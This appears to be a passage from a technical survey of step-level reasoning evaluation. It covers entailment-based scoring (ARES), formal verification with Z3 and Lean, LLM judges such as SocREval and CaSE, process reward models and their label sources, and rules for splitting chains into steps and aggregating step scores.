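An entailment model rarely gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so You and colleagues accept uncertain steps only some of the time. They go through the chain repeatedly, starting from the source. For each step, a language model estimates the probability that the currently accepted statements entail it. The program then adds the step to the accepted statements with that probability, as if tossing a weighted coin, and moves on. A step's final score is the average of its entailment probabilities over N runs:

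score of step k = (1/N) Σᵢ p(statements accepted in run i entail step k)

Suppose the source entails "3 * 12 = 38" with probability 0.2. The next step, "38 - 8 = 30", is entailed with probability 0.9 if the program has accepted the previous step and 0.1 if it has not. Over many runs, the score for "38 - 8 = 30" approaches 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the program accepted every earlier step, the score would be 0.9.

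The "guarantees" in the paper's title concern the number of runs. For a chain of m steps, if N is at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²), then with probability at least 1 - δ every score is within ε of the value that infinitely many runs would give. For ten steps and ε = δ = 0.1, this requires 265 runs. The formula limits only sampling error. If the entailment model gives a high probability to a miscalculated step, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can only improve on an entailment model that is already accurate on single steps.

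They compared ARES with other methods on four datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probabilities. PRMBench contains mathematics solutions, some with modified steps, and DeltaBench contains long model-written chains. They built the other two from abstract rules and cooking recipes, removing a rule or ingredient so that an error carried over into later steps. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

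| Dataset | ARES | Entailment from all earlier steps | Entailment from source only | Judge model, whole chain | Better of two ReCEval scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 | 0.483 |
| Abstract rules | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.513 |
| Recipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 | 0.396 |

ARES performs far better than the other methods on chains of abstract rules. In one of these chains, a step uses a nonexistent rule to derive the symbol SG, and the next step uses a real rule to derive C6 from SG. The judge model and the method that checks entailment from all earlier steps both give the second step a score of 1.00, while ARES gives it 0.00. ARES's macro-F1 stays at 0.89 or higher for chains of up to 50 steps.

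On PRMBench and DeltaBench, ARES has little or no advantage over the best alternative. You and colleagues explain that errors spread less in these chains and that annotators did not always label inherited errors. With the smaller model Qwen3-4B, ARES led on abstract rules but trailed another method on each of the other three datasets. There is good evidence that ARES solves the problem of inherited error when its entailment model can judge each inference, but little evidence yet that this helps much on ordinary chains.

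ReCEval's low figures are unsurprising, since its correctness scores either cover only one step or compare two statements at a time. You et al. point out that such methods cannot detect errors that depend on several earlier claims. You et al. did not test information gain.

Checking a chain from beginning to end can also identify the wrong step as the source of an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a faulty step may look plausible until its consequences appear. Suppose a chain contains a misreading of the pens problem, "Ann gives away 8 boxes", and continues "3 - 8 = -5 boxes are left". A checker might accept the misreading and flag the subtraction, because a negative number of boxes is obviously absurd. Both PARC and ARES would then treat the subtraction, not the misreading, as the source of the error.

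### Translating steps into formal logic

Translating the chain into logic allows a solver to replace the entailment model's estimate with a definite result. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes each step as a logical formula, and Z3, an automatic solver, checks it against the formulas accepted so far. The step passes if its formula follows from them and is marked as a contradiction if the formula's negation follows.

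Often neither is the case, because the chain omits a premise. The language model then proposes extra premises from the source or from common sense, and Z3 checks whether they are sufficient. In one example, the source says Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain's conclusion is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This follows once the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. "At most 15" would not follow. Feng and colleagues call that a contradiction, but by their definitions it would be an "ungrounded" step, since someone who is at most 18 could be 15 or younger.

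A chain passes only if every step does. The table shows the results for chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also did the translation.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among all chains | Correct answers among passing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (formal rules in English) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

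On ProofWriter, passing is strong evidence that the answer is correct, but on BioASQ it raises the share of correct answers by only three percentage points. Most chains fail, including about three quarters of those with correct answers on BioASQ and more than four fifths on SARA. Some of these chains probably contain faulty steps, but Feng and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human labels for each step, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Other chains failed because of contradictions or because the model could not translate a step.

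The extra premises account for most of the coverage. Without them, the pass rate was between 0.6% and 3.3%. But they also let a bad argument pass if the model invents a false premise to support it. A judge model found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the dataset. Feng and colleagues note that Z3 proves only that the translated chain follows from the premises, and that both the translation and the premises may be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that addresses false premises by combining logical checks with fact-checking against outside sources.

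Translation is easier when a problem has a small, fixed vocabulary. *SymStep* (2026) applies formal checks to puzzles in which every deduction assigns a property to a person or rules one out. In one chain, the model correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer but lists him as the teacher in its final answer. A program that records each assignment can catch this contradiction without estimating any probabilities.

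For mathematics, *Safe* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2025) uses Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A language model writes a small Lean theorem for each step. If the step rearranges an inequality, for example, the theorem takes the old inequality as its premise and the new one as its goal. An automatic prover then looks for a proof. Each step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, the translation into Lean failed, the prover succeeded, or the prover failed.

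A step can be correct even if its proof fails, because the language model may have written the wrong theorem or the prover may have run out of attempts. In some experiments, provers with a limited number of attempts proved more than 80% of the theorems. Because of these failures, Liu and colleagues train a small neural network to turn the sequence of states into a score for the whole chain. This score is an estimate based partly on proofs, so it can be high even if Lean has not verified every step.

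A successful proof can also mislead if it proves a different statement from the one in the reasoning chain. *HERMES* (2025) reduces this risk by translating each Lean statement back into ordinary language and having a model compare it with the original step. Lean can express most steps in algebra and number theory, but Liu and colleagues found geometry and combinatorics harder to translate, so many steps in those subjects may get no verdict.

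## Having a language model judge the steps, by prompting or by training

A large language model can assess almost any step written in ordinary words, whereas Lean and Z3 can check only steps that have been translated into formal language. Evaluators either prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge or train a model only to score steps. With a good prompt, a judge's ratings agree with human ratings much better than ROSCOE or ReCEval scores do, but its verdicts depend on how well it can solve the problem itself. A trained scorer costs less to run, and what its scores mean depends on where its training labels came from.

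### SocREval

He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, asked GPT-4 whether a model's response answers the question in a well-justified way, and had it give an overall score from 1 to 5. They then added three instructions, which they named after techniques of the Socratic method:

- *Definition* tells the judge to consider both the explanation and the answer.
- *Maieutics* has the judge write an analysis of the response before scoring it.
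- *Dialectic* has the judge write its own response to the question first and take it into account.

With all three, the judge solves the problem, uses its own solution to analyze the chain, and then gives a score. Because the score covers the whole chain, an evaluator has to read the analysis to find out which step failed.

He and colleagues tested the method on four of the human-labeled datasets from *ROSCOE*. The table gives Somers' D for overall quality.

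| Metric | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ROSCOE, no reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Best ReCEval | 0.36 | not tested | not tested | not tested | |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with Definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with Maieutics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 with Dialectic | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
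| SocREval (all three) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The plain prompt does better than the best ROSCOE and ReCEval scores on every dataset except e-SNLI. Compared with the best ROSCOE scores that use a human reference, SocREval does equally well on GSM8K (0.81) and better on e-SNLI (0.43).

Which instruction helps depends on the dataset. Asking the judge to write an analysis first more than doubles D on e-SNLI, where it has to notice a subtle difference between two sentences. Asking it to solve the problem first helps most on GSM8K. None of the instructions helps much on CosmosQA.

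Changing the prompt's wording or its worked example made little difference. The average D had a standard deviation of 0.01 across six versions of the prompt, and the same across six worked examples. SocREval costs more than the plain prompt because the judge reads and writes more text, but the cost is less than 2.1 times as high, a modest increase for raising D from 0.40 to 0.58. He and colleagues acknowledge that ROSCOE and ReCEval are cheaper to run.

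The 0.82 correlation on GSM8K is weaker evidence about steps than it looks. Human raters gave lower scores to chains with wrong answers, while plain GPT-4 tended to overrate those chains. SocREval greatly reduced this overrating, so part of its improvement probably comes from noticing that the final answer is wrong. As with ROUGE-L on the same dataset, the correlation doesn't show how well the method finds faulty steps behind right answers. GPT-4 was also judging chains written by GPT-3, a much weaker model, and He and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 could judge its own chains.

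### Is the judge's own solution a reference?

SocREval is reference-free in that the evaluator supplies only the source and the chain. But the judge first writes its own worked solution, then compares the chain with it. He et al. liken this solution to the "pseudo references" of summarization research, which are machine-made texts used in place of human-written ones.

The results suggest that the solution works much like a reference. Writing it raised D by 0.17 on GSM8K, where correct solutions to a problem must end in the same number. The gain was between 0.01 and 0.07 on the other three datasets, where there is less to compare.

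Unlike ROUGE, a judge could give chain A full marks even if its own solution multiplied 3 by 12.

The weakness is that nobody has checked the judge's own solution. If the judge makes the same mistake as chain B and adds the 8 pens, its answer will also be 44, and the chain will seem correct. Mistakes that the judge shares with the chain's writer are the hardest to detect, and they are probably most common when both are the same model. If the judge makes a mistake that the chain avoids, it may reject correct work. SocREval needs no human-written reference, but it still uses the judge's solution as one. Before relying on such a judge, an evaluator should find out how often it solves similar problems correctly.

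### What the judge sees and what it returns

Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish three formats for judge prompts:

- The judge sees the whole chain and decides whether it is correct.
- The judge sees the whole chain and names the first wrong step.
- The judge sees the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, and assesses only the new step.

The first two formats need one request per chain. Naming the first wrong step gives more information than a single verdict, but leaves every later step without a label. Judging one step at a time labels every step, but the judge has to read more text because each request includes all the earlier steps. For a chain of 40 equally long steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps of text instead of 40, and it reads the problem 40 times instead of once.

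Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, give another reason for the step-by-step format. A judge that knows how a chain ends may read too much sense into an early step or overlook an early flaw. Their method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), therefore hides everything after the step being judged. The judge assesses whether the step is relevant, meaning that it fits the problem and addresses a necessary part of it, and coherent, meaning that it follows logically from the earlier steps. Their "relevance" combines groundedness with utility, and their "coherence" is closer to what this report calls validity.

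The test of the method used 100 model-written solutions each from GSM8K and MATH, half of them with errors. Three experts in mathematics education labeled every step. The table gives macro-F1 on the GSM8K solutions. The first number in each cell is for a judge that sees the whole solution, and the second is for CaSE.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.523, 0.588 | 0.498, 0.611 | 0.419, 0.636 |
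| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.700, 0.725 | 0.725, 0.765 | 0.719, 0.788 |
| GPT-4o | 0.733, 0.737 | 0.759, 0.772 | 0.745, 0.788 |

Hiding later steps helps the small model considerably. For GPT-4o, it makes almost no difference to relevance and little to coherence, the two aspects the method is meant to measure. On MATH, GPT-4o's scores for these aspects rose by only 0.007 and 0.001, and Qwen2.5-32B's score for coherence fell from 0.700 to 0.681. The gains in correctness are larger and more consistent. Do and colleagues credit the absence of hindsight, but a judge might also do better with less text to process. PARC, which showed models only a step's premises, also improved the detection of new errors.

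Hiding later steps can also remove evidence of an error. If a chain misreads the pens problem as "Ann gives away 8 boxes", it later produces a negative number of boxes, but a CaSE judge assesses the misreading without that clue.

The expert labels give some reason to measure relevance and coherence as well as correctness. Among GSM8K solutions with at least one incorrect step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest. There were only about 50 such solutions, so the percentages are uncertain.

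### Agreement with human raters

Recent studies disagree about how closely judges' scores match people's. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, ten annotators rated 500 samples without seeing the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge was within one point of the human score on a five-point scale 78% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Its scores were also within one point of those from two stronger models, 82% of the time for GPT-4o and 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

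The judge also received the correct answer to each problem, which made its task easier than judging from the source and chain alone. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, because if most chains deserve a 4 or a 5, a judge that gave every chain a 4 would nearly always meet it. The rank correlation is better evidence, because a judge can't achieve one by giving every chain the same score.

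Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, report much weaker agreement between judge models and human raters. They had GPT-5.4 analyze 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students rated how comprehensively GPT-5.4 covered each step, compared with the court's own reasoning. Three judge models then followed the same protocol. Their rank correlations with the students' average ratings were 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7.

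The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges consistently measure something different from what the humans measure.

The students' disagreement makes that conclusion less secure. They were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but their ratings clustered at the top of the scale, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance. An average of such ratings is very noisy, and even a perfect judge could not predict the noise. As a rough estimate, if one student's reliability is 0.09, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23 for the average of three. A perfect judge could then expect a correlation of at most about √0.23 = 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable against that limit, but Claude's 0.16 is still poor.

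Some of the disagreement does seem to be about substance. The students found the most serious weaknesses in the fourth step, where the court weighs the interests of both sides, whereas the judges scored the third step lowest for two of the three prompts. But students and judges ranked the three prompts in the same order of quality. Judges may therefore be good enough to compare two ways of prompting a model on average, but unreliable about a single legal argument.

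The two studies differ in subject, judges and type of rating, so they don't give a general figure for how reliable judges are. An evaluator needs a sample of human ratings from the task being evaluated. At least two people should rate each item, because otherwise nobody can tell a bad judge from an ambiguous question.

### How a long chain can sway the judge

A reasoning chain gives the judge evidence to examine, but it is also an argument for its own conclusion. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how seeing the chain affects a judge's decision about whether an answer is correct. Judges saw first the answer alone, then the answer with the long chain that led to it.

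On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows how two judges responded.

| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with chain | Right verdicts, answer only | Right verdicts, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The chains led the weaker judge to accept almost every answer. The stronger judge found errors in them and became more accurate, but also too strict. Wrongly rejected answers rose from 2.2% to 10.2% of the total, so it rejected 44% of the correct ones.

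Reasoning chains can sway strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge accepted more answers after reading them. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look plausible even when they are wrong.

They also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into chains, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of a chain, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The statements had no bearing on whether the answer was right, so the verdicts partly reflected how smoothly the chain read. A judge that scores steps for validity could likewise mark a chain down for digressing.

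The experiment measured verdicts on answers, not scores for steps, and the judges had to respond without reasoning first. SocREval's instructions might reduce the effect, but Tu and colleagues did not test this. They add that checking an argument is usually harder than checking its answer, so a model that can't tell whether the answer is right is unlikely to judge the steps reliably.

### Process reward models and human step labels

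A prompted judge generates text for every verdict, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of steps to score. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a language model trained to output a number at the end of each step, and it scores all the steps in one pass over the chain. Since these models process text from left to right, each score depends only on the problem and the steps so far, as in CaSE. The older alternative, an *outcome reward model*, gives one score to the whole solution.

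For a chain of K steps with labels yᵢ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and scores rᵢ between 0 and 1, training minimizes

-Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 - yᵢ) log(1 - rᵢ)]

A step labeled good with a score of 0.9 adds -ln 0.9 = 0.11 to this loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 1.61. Minimizing the loss trains the model to predict the labels, whatever they measure.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced *PRM800K*, the best-known set of human labels. It has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The solutions came from a version of GPT-4. People who could see the correct final answer marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous). The training labels stop at the first incorrect step, which avoids having to decide how to label later steps that build on the error.

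Human labeling is expensive, so Lightman and colleagues mostly gave labelers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the human labelers, this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random.

They then used the PRM to pick the best of 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Its picks were correct on 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. This is good evidence that step labels help find correct answers, but only indirect evidence that the step scores are accurate.

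### Labels from continuations

Human labels are too expensive for most projects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation that needs only the correct final answer. They measure a step's utility in the broader sense, by having a language model continue from the step N times and counting the correct answers:

- soft label = (continuations with the correct answer)/N
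- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation has the correct answer, otherwise 0

The table applies this to the pens problem, whose answer is 28, with invented counts for eight continuations.

| Step | Continuations ending in 28 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 * 12 = 36" | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| "3 * 12 = 38" | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| "36 + 8 = 44 pens are left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
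| "The answer is probably 28" | 8 | 1 | 1 | No, it is a guess |

The miscalculation in the second row gets a hard label of 1 because two continuations recalculated the product instead of using the 38. The guess gets the best label. The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems, where a correct first step can get a 0 because the model never finishes the solution.

Running more continuations doesn't fix the hard label, because it gives a label of 1 to more wrong steps as well as to more correct steps on hard problems. If each continuation from a wrong step has a probability q of recovering, the step gets a label of 1 with probability 1 - (1 - q)^N, where N is the number of continuations. For q = 0.1, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32.

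Wang, Li and colleagues observed this effect when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. With more continuations, hard labels became less accurate and soft labels came closer to the human labels. Another method, which accepts a step if an entailment model classifies it as entailed by any step of a reference solution, was 61% to 76% accurate.

The 86% figure would probably be lower on other problems, because GSM8K is easy and the model that wrote the continuations had trained on the same problems. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed those problems from its training data, the labels matched human labels noticeably less well.

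Their PRM still picks answers well. From 256 attempts by a 67-billion-parameter model, it chose a correct answer on 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of a set of MATH problems, while the most common answer was correct on 88.2% and 45.4%. It also did better on MATH than a PRM trained on *PRM800K*. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to their larger dataset and to the difference between the GPT-4 solutions in *PRM800K* and those of the open models they tested.

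### Why the two kinds of label disagree

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team found a more basic difference. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of label: continuations, verdicts by a judge model, and the human labels of *PRM800K*. They tested each PRM on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding the first wrong step in *ProcessBench*.

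The two tests ranked the three kinds of labels in opposite orders. For choosing solutions, continuation labels came first, with 65.9% correct answers on average, followed by judge labels (65.3%) and human labels (64.9%). For finding the wrong step, human labels did much better, with an F1 of 56.5, than judge labels (46.5) and continuation labels (40.1). The human dataset was the smallest, at 264,000 samples compared with 860,000 for each of the others.

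Zhang and colleagues explain that a human label records whether a step is correct, which is fixed once the step is written, while a continuation label predicts what will happen next and depends on which model continues the solution. In this report's terms, human labels measure validity and continuation labels measure utility. Choosing solutions by their answers rewards utility, so a PRM trained to predict right answers has an advantage there, even if it can't tell a sound step from a lucky one.

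That weakness is severe on solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step, where a step metric should be most useful. *ProcessBench* has 259 such solutions among its hardest problems. A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the faulty step in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on human labels.

The three PRMs differed little in choosing solutions, and all did slightly worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%), so their ranking on that test is weak evidence by itself. The gap in finding errors is too large to dismiss.

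### Filtering labels by agreement

Labels from continuations and labels from a judge contain different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on them found wrong steps much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

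At this stage, the filter had only matched the judge, though with less data. Zhang and colleagues then used the same filter to build a final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored an F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge used for filtering. It also found the faulty step in 56.0% of the 259 solutions with right answers. When it picked among eight solutions, its choice was correct 67.6% of the time, finally beating the most common answer. Combining the two label sources can therefore produce a scorer better than either source, at least for mathematics.

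Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues reason that a correct step should be labeled 1, and that a soft label of 0.6 penalizes it for the difficulty of the problem. They also found that results got worse as they required more successful continuations to count a step as correct. A stricter requirement makes it less likely that a wrong step is labeled correct because of one lucky continuation, but it also labels many correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

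Filtering for agreement between two sources cannot remove mistakes that both make. If a judge overlooks a wrong step and one continuation recovers from it, the step passes the filter with a positive label. Filtering may also discard difficult solutions more often, since the sources are most likely to disagree on those.

### Other sources of step labels

The quality of a judge's labels can depend on the type of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search for documents before they answer, using labels from the model QwQ-32B. The researchers labeled 50 chains and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's labels. They also compared its labels with those of a frontier model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The instructions asked whether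 a reasoning step adds new useful information, which *PRO-Step* describes as inherently subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 is imprecise, but a judge with 84% overall agreement can still label reasoning steps poorly, and those matter most here.

Researchers can avoid relying on opinions to label steps by generating the reasoning chains themselves. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step of a synthetic chain lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion. A step's label depends only on whether the step is valid given the ones before it. The labels are clean, but the steps are far more explicit than those models normally write.

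*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from formal checks in Lean, which can reject a sound step because of how it is written in Lean. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x - y divides x^m - y^m, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the Lean version refers to the relevant theorem in a form that the software does not accept. The method also labels a true step as wrong if the solution doesn't justify it, while *ProcessBench* does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A PRM trained on one of these rules will seem to make mistakes when tested on the other.

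### Scoring validity and redundancy separately

A single number per step can't distinguish a wrong step from a pointless one. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, introduced ReasonEval to keep the two apart. They trained a model on *PRM800K* to estimate the probability of each of its three labels, and combined these into two scores:

- validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)
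- redundancy = p(neutral)

Suppose the model gives the step "One box holds more pens than Ann gives away" probabilities of 0.15 for positive, 0.80 for neutral and 0.05 for negative. Its validity is 0.95 and its redundancy is 0.80, so the step is correct but unnecessary. For "36 + 8 = 44 pens are left", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, validity is 0.10 and redundancy is 0.05. In published results, higher validity is better but higher redundancy is worse.

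The redundancy score is only as reliable as the neutral label, which Lightman and colleagues used for ambiguous steps, including those that are subtly misleading or make a poor suggestion without being wrong. A misleading step is a more serious problem than a redundant one, but both raise the redundancy score.

*VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subjects besides mathematics, uses instructions that define the middle category more narrowly. An "OK" step is correct and easy to verify but adds little, for example by restating something or offering encouragement. A "GOOD" step is correct and verifiable, and must also be a sensible move towards a solution, even if the approach later fails. This is a useful compromise between validity and utility because a reasonable attempt gets credit whether or not it succeeds. A step is also labelled "BAD" if verifying it would take extensive effort, so a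 correct but difficult calculation can count against a chain.

Whether the extra category helps depends on the purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues saw little difference between training with two categories and with three, but they used their PRM to select and train models, where a redundant step usually doesn't harm the answer. Measuring redundancy is more useful for someone who wants short, readable explanations.

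A prompted judge and a PRM can also give very different scores to the same chains. *Filtered Reasoning Score* compared its judge's ratings with a PRM's scores and found a rank correlation of 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.78 among the chains in which the model that wrote them was most confident. Neither figure shows which scorer was right, but 0.15 is low enough that results from one kind of scorer cannot replace results from the other.

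### Scorers that reason before scoring

An ordinary PRM produces a score without first writing any analysis. *Generative verifiers*, as Lee and Hockenmaier describe them, first write a critique, then use a small additional output to turn the chain and the critique into a score. They combine a judge's written analysis with a PRM's numerical training.

A language model probably judges reasoning more accurately when it reasons before giving its verdict. Asking GPT-4 for an analysis before its score raised SocREval's average D from 0.40 to 0.52, the largest gain from any one instruction. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the prompted judge o1-mini, which reasons at length before it responds, had an F1 of 87.9 on *ProcessBench*, while GPT-4o had 61.9. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

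A model can also judge steps well without writing out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM, which generates no text, scored 73.5 on the same test, slightly above the 71.5 of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model more than four times its size. For someone scoring millions of steps during training, a PRM trained on carefully filtered labels may be the only practical choice. When there are only a few hundred chains to score, written critiques take little compute, and a person can read them to see why a step got a low score.

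## Splitting a chain into steps and combining the scores

A process reward model scores each step, but comparing two chains requires a single score for each chain. That score depends on how the evaluator splits the chain into steps and how it combines the step scores. Either choice can reverse a ranking, but papers often explain these choices only in an appendix.

### Where a step ends

The simplest rules end a step at every full stop or every line break. Splitting at full stops works for explanations in ordinary prose, but a mathematical derivation can run through several equations without one. Splitting at line breaks works for models that give each step its own paragraph, and Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines to train their PRMs. But Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a chain's layout depends heavily on the model's training examples. The same rule can therefore produce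 long steps for one model and short ones for another.

An evaluator can also split a chain into single claims, like the units ReCEval extracts. This suits fact-checking because a sentence can contain both true and false claims.

A language model can divide the chain by its content. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced all line breaks with spaces and had a language model divide the text again, so that related lines stayed together and each step was a distinct piece of reasoning. This method suits long chains and comparisons between models that format their output differently. It takes more computation, and the model may divide the same chain differently on another run.

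Splitting a chain at signal words takes less compute than having a language model mark the steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) starts a new step at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. On chains from one 7-billion-parameter model, this rule agreed with GPT-5 Mini's boundaries 91.5% of the time. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) finds signal words automatically by counting which words most often open a block of text across many chains.

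### ReCEval's test of step size

Prasad and colleagues compared three step sizes on their altered EntailmentBank chains. When a premise and a conclusion were swapped, ReCEval's correctness scores had a Somers' D of 0.38 with sentences as steps, 0.28 with single claims and 0.13 with the whole chain as one step. Sentences also did better than single claims on hallucinations, and better than the whole chain on every type of error.

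If the whole chain is one step, the test covers only the final conclusion, and a mistake in the middle can go undetected. Steps made of single claims probably do worse because they separate a conclusion from the premise beside it. Separating claims within a sentence is still useful, since D for negations rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when the consistency score compared only the sentences' conclusions instead of whole sentences.

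The result may not carry over to other material. EntailmentBank's sentences are short and usually draw one conclusion each, which favors sentences as steps.

### Four ways to combine the scores

For a chain of K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, the common rules are:

- minimum = the lowest of the scores
- mean = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K
- product = r₁ × … × r_K
- last step = r_K

The table applies them to three invented chains.

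| Chain | Minimum | Mean | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one bad: 0.95, 0.95, 0.2, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Five mediocre steps: 0.7 each | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Twenty good steps: 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The mean ranks the chain with the bad step above the mediocre one, although that step may have ruined the argument. The last-step score does the same, by a wider margin. The products of their step scores are almost equal, so only the minimum clearly ranks the mediocre chain higher.

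If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and errors occur independently, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain contains no error. Some penalty for length is reasonable, since longer chains have more chances to go wrong. But many scorers rarely give even a perfect step more than 0.95, which makes the product depend mostly on length. Five steps scored at 0.95 have a product of 0.77, and twenty have a product of 0.36. With 36 such steps, the product is lower than that of the five-step chain with the bad step. Splitting the same text into smaller steps also lowers the product, so products are comparable only if the evaluator divided all the chains by the same rule.

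*Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean, the K-th root of the product. This removes the penalty for length, so the twenty-step chain scores 0.95 again. The chain with the bad step gets 0.696, just below the mediocre chain's 0.700. However, a bad step matters less in a longer chain. If one of the twenty good steps had scored 0.2, the geometric mean would still be 0.88.

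### When a chain is better than its worst step

ReCEval and ROSCOE's contradiction scores use the worst case because one invalid inference can invalidate an argument. This is right for a proof in which every step supports the conclusion, but a chain can also contain steps that the conclusion doesn't depend on. If a model miscalculates how many pens fit in two boxes and never uses the result, the mistake doesn't weaken the support for its answer, but the worst-case score is as low as if the answer had depended on it.

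For informativeness, the assumption is weaker still, since a useful step may only prepare for the next one.

Longer chains are also more likely to trigger false alarms, as with ROSCOE's contradiction scores. If a scorer wrongly gives a very low score to one sound step in 100, at random, a sound chain of five steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm and one of 200 steps has an 87% chance. Because the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step, it cannot distinguish a chain with one serious error from a chain with ten.

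### Which rule finds right answers

The best rule depends partly on what the step scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and minimum suit scores that measure whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on continuations predicts whether the chain will end in the right answer. Its last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying its predictions would count the same information repeatedly.

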